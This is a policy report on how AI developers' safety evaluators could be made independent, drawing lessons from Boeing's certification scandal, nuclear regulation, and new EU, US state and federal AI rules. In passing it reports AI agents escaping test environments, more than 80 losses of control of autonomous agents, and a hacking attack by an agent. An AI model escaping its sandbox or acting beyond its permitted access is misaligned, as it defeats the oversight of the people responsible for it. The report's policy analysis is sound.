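In these cases, the committee does not show that a manager ordered anyone to keep quiet. Boeing's staff asked whether the design broke a rule, decided that it did not, and took the matter no further. Protection from dismissal would probably not have changed that, but a duty to tell the FAA about surprising results might have. AI evaluators could do the same if a model behaved strangely in a test that the developer's safety framework did not require.

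One representative helped play down the software. In 2013 Boeing staff feared that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. The representative approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later told the committee that its staff had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but according to the meeting record they would use it only inside the company.

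### How common was undue pressure?

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX certification work, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% (about 200) said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert.

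If the unit was about as large in 2016 as in 2019, roughly a third of it took part. People with a complaint may have been more likely to answer, although others may have hesitated to report pressure to the employer that was applying it. Respondents also decided what counted as undue pressure, and the survey can't show how many approvals the pressure affected. When the committee asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the 39%, he replied that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But employees who know how to report pressure may still be afraid to do so.

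The FAA commissioned the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to survey FAA staff. Between October 2019 and February 2020, MITRE invited all 7,147 employees of the agency's aviation safety organisation to respond, and 1,814 (25%) did. It also interviewed executives and labour leaders and held 25 focus groups in six cities. Of the survey respondents, 43% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. Among those in the service that certifies aircraft, 54% thought so, and 56% believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

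The survey can't establish what most FAA staff thought, because three-quarters of those MITRE invited did not reply, and those who did were answering after two crashes and months of public criticism. Still, the 43% represents about 780 safety employees who doubted the system they were running, or 11% of everyone invited.

Pressure on the FAA matters because a Boeing employee who resists her manager needs a regulator that will support her. One FAA employee told MITRE that meetings with Boeing felt like "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The committee found that senior FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

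The FAA had earlier warnings about divided loyalties. In a 2015 settlement over production and compliance problems, it made Boeing agree that the two most senior people in its delegation programme would not advocate for the company. Claims Journal (2020) reports that in June 2019 and March 2020 the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on unit members. Both aircraft had crashed by then, and the rule against interference was more than 13 years old.

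### What the 2020 reform law changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing still selects the members of its unit, but since January 2022 each new member has also needed the FAA's individual approval. The agency has 30 days to decide on an application and can withdraw its approval later. It may not return the power of approval to the company.

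Under the Act, neither Boeing nor the FAA may stop unit members and agency staff from talking to each other. A member who is worried about a sensor can now call an FAA engineer without going through the company's administrator. Because members may choose not to call, Congress separately required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including how a system that can move the flight controls without the pilots' command might fail. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating checks on critical systems.

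Supervisors at airliner manufacturers can now face civil fines for interfering with a unit member's delegated work. The 2005 rule held only the company responsible. The Act defines interference as harassment, threats and similar behaviour intended to influence a member improperly, or as giving the member other duties that conflict with the delegated work. A bad pay review given without threats or harassment may not meet that definition.

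A year after the Act passed, Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published accounts from seven named whistleblowers. They concluded that the FAA's oversight offices were still understaffed and that the risk of undue pressure remained, according to Taddonio (2021), writing for PBS. National Law Review's *How Many Whistleblowers Does It Take to Make Flying Safe* quotes one whistleblower on the "untenable position" of having to test engines for the FAA while preparing them to pass those tests. Accounts from seven people who came forward cannot show how common such conflicts were. The report also came too early to assess the individual approvals, which began the following month.

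### The 2024 expert panel and delegation since then

The Act also set up an expert panel to review how airliner manufacturers used their delegated authority. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, according to the FAA's *Final report* (2024). It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, and had communicated effectively about members' independence. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, which help decide who loses work in a cutback. The panel concluded that this possibility of retaliation affected how well members could do their delegated work, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024).

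Suppose a unit member refuses to approve a part and the aircraft programme misses a deadline. Eight months later, her manager gives her a smaller raise than her colleagues get and ranks her near the bottom of the team, citing poor teamwork. Nobody has threatened her, and the FAA would have to compare years of pay decisions to find a pattern. *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447* notes that in May 2024 Congress set a deadline for unit members to complete ethics training, but this training does little to restrain the people who set their pay.

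Unit members also still faced more direct pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The member's judgement was sound, but the FAA did not propose the penalty until more than a year and a half later.

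The FAA had already renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 1, 2025. According to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025), the agency said it had seen improvements in most of the areas it monitored, which included Boeing's policies against interference. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing some of the airworthiness certificates that each finished 737 MAX and 787 needs. The FAA had taken this work back in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so the agency would keep inspecting aircraft itself.

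By mid-July 2026 the FAA had not rewritten the main delegation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations to include the new protections. Individual approval and direct contact therefore depend on the Act, and someone who read only the regulations would miss them.

### Internal regulation at British nuclear sites

British nuclear operators also employ people to check safety, but these employees do not act for the regulator. Their job is to question decisions that could affect nuclear safety and make managers justify them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses the sites, normally expects an operator to have this kind of internal regulation function or an equivalent. The licence requires adequate staff and a nuclear safety committee, and at least one member independent of the operation must be present at every committee meeting.

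ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) explains how the regulator's inspectors should assess this work. The table groups the main features they should look for.

| Feature | What an ONR inspector looks for |
|---|---|
| Independence | Staff who have no management responsibility for the activity, no stake in it and no part in the original decision, and who never assess their own work |
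| Separation from advisers | A clear division between people who help managers make decisions and people who challenge those decisions |
| Authority | Freedom to examine any area, and to advise managers to stop work |
| Access to the board | A direct reporting line to the most senior nuclear safety director and, through that person, to the board |
| Influence on decisions | Written replies to letters of concern, and a requirement for the function's agreement before significant steps such as restarting a plant |
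| Competence | Enough staff for the hazards on the site, with technical training and the standing to persuade directors |
| Follow-up | Planned audits, inspections prompted by particular problems, and checks that managers have fixed what they promised to fix |
| Outside review | Periodic independent reviews of the function, and peer review by other organisations |

Suppose an operator wants to restart a reactor after replacing a pump, and an internal regulator thinks the pump was not tested for long enough. She can withhold her agreement and send managers a letter of safety concern. If they disagree, they should reply formally and record their reasons. An ONR inspector who visits six months later can read both documents and judge whether the managers answered her concern well. Such letters would be easy to introduce at an AI developer, where an overruled evaluator may leave no written record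 that an outsider can find.

These features guide inspectors' judgement but do not bind operators. The industry's own guide, the Safety Directors' Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025), is not mandatory either, and it leaves each operator responsible for empowering and supporting its internal regulators. ONR's list has no specific item on pay or dismissal, although an inspector could ask about both under ONR's broad definition of independence.

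Strong internal regulators let ONR send its own inspectors where they are most useful, but an internal regulator's agreement to a restart does not count as ONR's approval. If an operator's internal regulators are weak, the site loses one layer of protection, whereas at Boeing a unit member's signature can be the last check on a part before the aircraft flies.

### The case for and against delegation

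Delegation lets a regulator use expertise that it could not hire. The FAA argues that delegation extends its rigour to more professionals and multiplies the technical expertise available for each aircraft. An engineer who has worked on a control system for five years will know things about it that an official won't learn from reading the paperwork for a week.

The FAA could not examine every part itself. American civil aviation included more than 200,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers when the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015), the transport department's internal watchdog, audited the programme. Aviation regulators around the world delegate some of their checks. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period when the FAA delegated heavily. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that record, but delegation evidently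 did not make flying in the United States dangerous.

Employees also see problems earlier than outsiders do. Boeing's representatives were discussing repeated MCAS activation more than two years before the first crash. An FAA official who later reviewed the finished documents might never have learned of the discussion. But nobody passed the early warning on to the FAA, so it didn't help the agency.

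The main argument against delegation is that it divides the employee's loyalties. One engineer told The Seattle Times that representatives under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that the new system removed this check. This is one person's account, but the change in incentives is plausible because the company now chose the representatives and managed the unit.

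Delegation can also weaken the regulator's own expertise. The review team that examined the MAX suggested that some FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the aircraft because they had not been involved enough. An agency without that expertise struggles to decide what to delegate next or to take work back. The inspector general found that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its aircraft. The FAA says it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, and it still issues the final certificate, but it has to trust most of the work behind that certificate.

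In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, its staff unions also objected to moving the agency's engineers from checks during certification to audits afterwards. They warned that an audit months or years later was unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that passengers would already be flying on the aircraft by then. An AI regulator that audited evaluations only after release would have the same problem, and a developer that had published a model's weights could not recall them.

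Delegation works best for routine checks against settled standards, where a regulator can repeat a few and see whether the company got them right. Few tests of dangerous AI capabilities are that routine or settled yet. Until more are, the British model is safer to copy, because the regulator can use what internal staff find without treating their approval as its own.

### Which devices could apply to AI evaluation staff?

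The table lists measures from both systems that a regulator could apply to a developer's internal evaluation team. Some go further than the originals to address the weaknesses at Boeing.

| Device | How it could work at an AI developer | What it would need from a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Approved procedures | The regulator approves the team's rules for choosing tests, rerunning them and reporting results | Legal power to reject the rules, and staff who can recognise a weak test |
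| Approval of individuals | The developer nominates senior evaluators, and the regulator accepts or rejects them by a deadline | Published qualifications, and enough experts to judge candidates |
| Direct contact | Evaluators may speak to the regulator without telling a manager | A secure channel, and named technical staff with time to answer |
| Ban on interference | Managers face personal fines for pressing evaluators, including through pay, rankings or cuts to computing budgets | Investigators, access to personnel records and power to impose fines |
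| Duty to report surprises | The developer reports unexpected dangerous behaviour even if it breaks no rule | A clear threshold, and people to read the reports |
| Reserved findings | The regulator makes the most serious or novel judgements itself | Its own testers, computing power and access to unreleased models |
| Letters of concern | Managers who overrule evaluators must record their reasons | A right to read every letter and reply |
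| Agreement before release | The evaluation team must agree before a model goes into wide use | Power to enforce the requirement, and a procedure for disputes |
| Suspension | The regulator stops accepting the team's results | Enough capacity to do the tests or hold back the release |

Direct contact would be one of the easiest measures to introduce. It would remove some of the uncertainty that surrounded the OpenAI dismissals, because staff would know of at least one outside body they could always talk to. Letters of concern would also be easy to introduce, since a regulator with a dozen technical staff could read them all and choose a few to investigate.

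Approving individuals would be harder. The FAA can judge a structural engineer by qualifications and experience that the industry has recognised for decades, but AI evaluation has few equivalents. Strict criteria might exclude some of the best testers, while the regulator might have to approve anybody the developer proposed if the criteria were vague. It could begin with the head of evaluation and one or two deputies, since it would have time to examine their records.

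Suspending a company's delegated authority requires more resources than any other oversight tool, because the regulator must be able to do the work itself. When the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, its own inspectors could issue them instead. An AI regulator without its own testers would have to either block every release or accept results it no longer trusted, so it would need to hire testers before delegating any evaluations.

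## What do AI laws and agreements require?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a developer's most capable AI models and fine the developer if it refuses. American authorities have no comparable power to test a model before anything goes wrong. They rely on published safety frameworks, a voluntary accord and the developers' consent, although Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028.

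| Instrument | Internal evaluators' independence | Outside auditors or evaluators | Who can compel access | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No specific rule | The Commission may appoint experts independent of AI companies | The Commission | Powers in force since August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Enough independence for unbiased risk assessment; no retaliation | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Nobody under the code; the Commission under the Act | Published July 10, 2025 |
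| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor reports on how the company empowers senior staff | Annual audit; neither party may have a financial interest in the other | Nobody directly; the attorney general can seek penalties | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | An internal team checks the controls | An independent auditor or evaluator | Nobody | Signed September 29, 2026; no deadline |
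| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Companies write plans for managing severe risks | Verification organisations licensed by the government | Depends on the final text | Not law |

### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a legal category for models that could cause harm on a large scale. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks that they comply.

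Suppose a developer reports that its evaluation team found no sign that a new model deceives people. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the team's test records and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the records are inadequate, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Office can also ask for access to the source code. If the tests raise serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

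The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and they must be independent of every AI provider. The developer doesn't choose these experts, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose their embedded evaluators. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

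However, the three articles do not give the Commission a right to enter a developer's offices or question its staff. The AI Office has to know roughly which records it wants before it can demand them, whereas a nuclear inspector can enter a control room unannounced. The Act also does not specify who may appoint or dismiss a head of evaluation.

The Commission has started with the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار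 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there were and which happened in Europe. Both companies had told the Commission about their first incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

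The Commission can punish a company for hiding a test result, but it cannot obtain a result the company never had by requesting records. If a developer gives its evaluation team too little time or computing power to notice an escape, even an honest reply to the Commission will omit the escape. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that formal investigations are possible.

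### The EU's code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. The chapter on safety and security covers a company's internal organisation in more detail than the Act does.

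Signatories to the code must assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. The code separates four tasks: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring those who own them, and providing assurance that the measures work. This closely follows the Three Lines Model, with assurance as the third line. A head of internal audit, for example, might provide this assurance, and the findings should go to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. Signatories must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

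The code also lists indicators of a healthy risk culture. Staff who assess risks should have enough independence and the right incentives to judge them without bias. The company should not retaliate, through dismissal or negative evaluations, against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. A rule against negative evaluations could help in cases like those at Boeing, where managers could punish an employee through pay and rankings. But these are only indicators, and the code does not require a board to approve the dismissal of a head of evaluation. OpenAI could satisfy much of this chapter without changing its safety teams' reporting line.

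Signatories also commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is practical because such evaluators are scarce, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms that good evaluators refuse. The AI Office would then have to ask what terms the developer had offered.

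In her interview with ECO and other outlets, Virkkunen described using outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the explicit commitment to use outsiders is in the code. A developer that hasn't signed the code might therefore argue that testing by its own staff is enough. The Commission could still reject that argument and test the model itself.

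### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law covers companies that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

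Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect in stages. From January 1, 2027, developers must file disclosure statements with a state agency, and safety staff gain whistleblower protections similar to those in California's SB 53. The audits and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

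The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out what makes an auditor independent:

| Feature | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience with specialists in the safety of such models | Whether the board or the managers choose; no state approval |
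| Pay | The developer may pay, but may not tie payment to the results | Future contracts as a reward for a mild report |
| Conflicts | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other; the report must disclose any conflicts among the audit staff | Whether other business counts as a financial interest |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Who settles a dispute over what is necessary |
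| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Whether the auditor may publicly dispute a redaction |

Some of these gaps could matter in practice. For example, Faculty's parent company sells Claude, so if Faculty wanted to audit Anthropic, an Illinois court might have to decide whether those sales counted as a financial interest. The Act also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report, which might make the next auditor reluctant to criticize the developer.

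The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These security rules protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend a finding if the company's lawyers challenge it later.

The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on its framework and published reports. In the earlier hypothetical, a team tests whether a model can help amateurs with laboratory protocols. If the developer had promised this test in its framework and the team skipped it, the auditor would have to report a material deviation. If the team ran a test that was far too easy but allowed under the framework, the company might still comply. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

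One clause could help internal evaluators more directly by requiring the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company designates and empowers the senior people responsible for them. A demanding auditor could use it to report that the head of evaluation had no access to the board or that managers had cut her budget, though a less demanding one could do little more than copy the organisation chart into the report.

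State officials also receive the redacted report, and the developer may redact the copy they ask to see. The developer must explain what kind of information it has removed and why, and keep the full report until five years after the model is no longer deployed. Only the attorney general can take a developer to court under the Act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, a 3% fine under the EU's rules would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

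The Act does not list refusing to show an auditor a file as a punishable violation. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the file did not meet the law's requirements, but by then the model might have been on sale for a year.

### New York and California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's SB 53, it mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. Sources disagree on whether it also requires an audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* says the act requires a single independent audit once a developer grows large enough for the law to apply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds nothing like Illinois's audit requirement in the New York or California law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315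 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also treats independent verification as new in Illinois and groups New York's amended law with those that rely on developers' own reports. The law firms are probably right, because they were comparing the laws for clients who must comply with them.

Two California bills from 2025 would regulate the people who check AI developers. AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency before doing AI audits that state law requires, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct to that agency. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

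That protection would encourage developers to volunteer for certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A public register of auditors would make misconduct easier to trace, but it would not by itself stop a developer from choosing a weak auditor or give a good one access to the developer's records. When Illinois adopted an audit requirement, neither bill had created one in California.

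### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

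The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's wording. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. It would empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that faults get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would make a separate assessment. An independent committee of the company's directors would receive reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

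The last commitment would fix a weakness in OpenAI's published procedures, under which directors learn about overruled warnings mainly from executives. If the teams reported to the committee in person, an executive could no longer summarise their findings first. But the text lets the company decide who writes the report, how often the committee meets and whether managers attend.

Nobody can enforce the US AI accord because it is not a statute or a regulation. It creates no regulator and sets no penalty or deadline. It does not define "independent", so each company can decide whether its auditor qualifies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI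 Accord*.

The accord has still had some influence, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to it. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might also be sued for deceiving the public. The suit would be over the false claim rather than the failure to follow the accord, so a company could avoid the risk by promising less. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

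### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would require outside review nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on July 23, 2026. Its requirements would depend on the developer's size and would include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

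The government would license private verification organisations to do the reviews. A verifier would have to judge whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This is a harder test than the one in Illinois, because a developer could follow its own framework perfectly and still fail. The government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of regulation and supports the bill.

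A licensed verifier that approves a model too easily in the hope of another contract risks losing its licence and, with it, all its clients. But the threat works only if the government can recognise bad work, and because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier may go years without one. Fathom wants officials to have more tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

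OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company called for mandatory national safety rules in September. It would probably find one federal audit easier to manage than several state ones.

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the House could vote on a combined AI bill in December, according to Saxena. News coverage through November mentions no hearing or vote. If Congress does not act before January, the bill will lapse. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is then in line to lead the committee that handles it, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. Democrats seem eager to investigate AI companies, but Lau and colleagues think it is unclear what form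 any new legislation would take and that the states may move faster.

Trahan's office says the bill's federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, Illinois and New York. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore end before the first audit takes place. If the Illinois law instead stays in force, it lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

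### Government testing by consent

Before August 2026 the European Commission, like every other government that wanted to test a model, depended on the developer to give it access. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for computer security work. But Anthropic met Commission officials four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, without agreeing to give them access. The UK's AI Security Institute was then the only public body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

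The institute is part of the British government and employs specialists who test models before and after release. As of autumn 2026, no British law gave it the right to demand access to a model. Its experience with Mythos shows that a developer who trusts the testers can give them good access voluntarily. But a developer can also end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, and officials who know this may hesitate to publish one. The Commission no longer needs a developer's consent to get access to models covered by the Act. Its powers are less certain over a model that a developer uses only internally and never sells in Europe.

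The United States has moved back towards government testing without making it compulsory. On his first day in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. On June 2, 2026, he signed a new order setting up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to clear up confusion about how the government would treat such models. The officials kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

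Secrecy makes a voluntary review even less useful to outsiders. If the public doesn't know which tests the government runs or what a developer must hand over, it learns very little from a statement that officials have reviewed a model. Officials may need to keep some test questions secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them, but they could still publish the terms of access.

### Investigations after harm

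Governments can already compel a developer to hand over evidence if they suspect it of breaking a general law. In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and the company's safety practices.

The lawsuit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight,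 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

The complaint also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office the company had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, investigators obtained a number that outsiders could not have worked out from OpenAI's published reports. The company's count may include minor events, and it does not mean there were 80 successful cyberattacks.

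OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI's lack of transparency still hides the full extent of its violations.

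California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but a court order would probably affect OpenAI's behaviour far more than the penalties.

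The OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee, is one of those defendants. During the case, Bonta's lawyers can seek internal documents and question witnesses under oath. They could ask whether evaluators warned about the test environment, who received any warning and whether the committee saw it. No embedded evaluator at OpenAI has comparable power to compel answers. But a lawsuit takes years, and this one began four months after the attack.

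The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, is conducting a wider inquiry. An official confirmed on September 30 that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. The companies under investigation may have done nothing unlawful. The Slaughter ruling lets the President dismiss the FTC's commissioners, so the inquiry's future may depend on the President, who has praised the industry for policing itself.

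### Binding rules or voluntary standards first?

Supporters of binding rules doubt that competing companies will restrain themselves. cash.ch reports Virkkunen's concern that commercial pressure could lead some developers to sell products they have not tested enough. Joseph Miller, who founded a British group that campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless governments step in. Daniel Didech, the Illinois law's House sponsor, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which each brought great benefits and serious dangers that governments responded to with safety measures.

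Two recent cases give these critics some support. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fell short of its pledge on access, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. Both companies may have had good reasons, but a law would have required them to persuade someone else before changing course.

The best argument for starting with voluntary standards is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well. If a legislature required a particular test in 2026, every model might pass it by 2028 and the test might no longer detect anything. Companies would still be paying for it and the public would still trust it. Voluntary agreements can change within weeks, and what evaluators learn from them can help lawmakers write better rules. The companies behind the White House Accord plan to meet regularly to develop voluntary standards.

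Developers also complain about having to follow different rules in different places. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a growing patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three states' laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed building national rules from matching state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism". The laws differ mainly in the audit requirement, which drew objections from the technology industry while Illinois debated the bill.

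The argument about immature tests applies to methods more than to independence. Lawmakers don't need to know the best test for biological risks to stop a developer from tying an auditor's fee to the result. They can guarantee access to test records, or require a developer's board to hear from its evaluators, without specifying what the evaluators should measure. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, because it would license verifiers and let them improve their methods.

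A shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason for delay. If several governments required annual audits at once, developers might compete for a handful of experienced organisations or hire general auditors who could check paperwork but not models. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing its law and starting the audits. Auditors can use that time to recruit and train staff, although the developers they audit may be hiring the same people.

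## Does independence change what evaluators report?

Rules that require independent evaluators assume that people report differently when the company they examine no longer controls their work. Researchers tested this assumption in a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. A package of reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories then reduced their emissions. The evidence that any single protection works is weaker. In another experiment, internal auditors became more cautious about disclosing fraud risks when they reported to the board's audit committee. Neither experiment involved AI, but they suggest how researchers could test AI evaluators.

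### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The smaller of these plants hire and pay a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose certification for a false report. But plants and auditors told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

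The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They put 233 of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average price and enough to cover the work.
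- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

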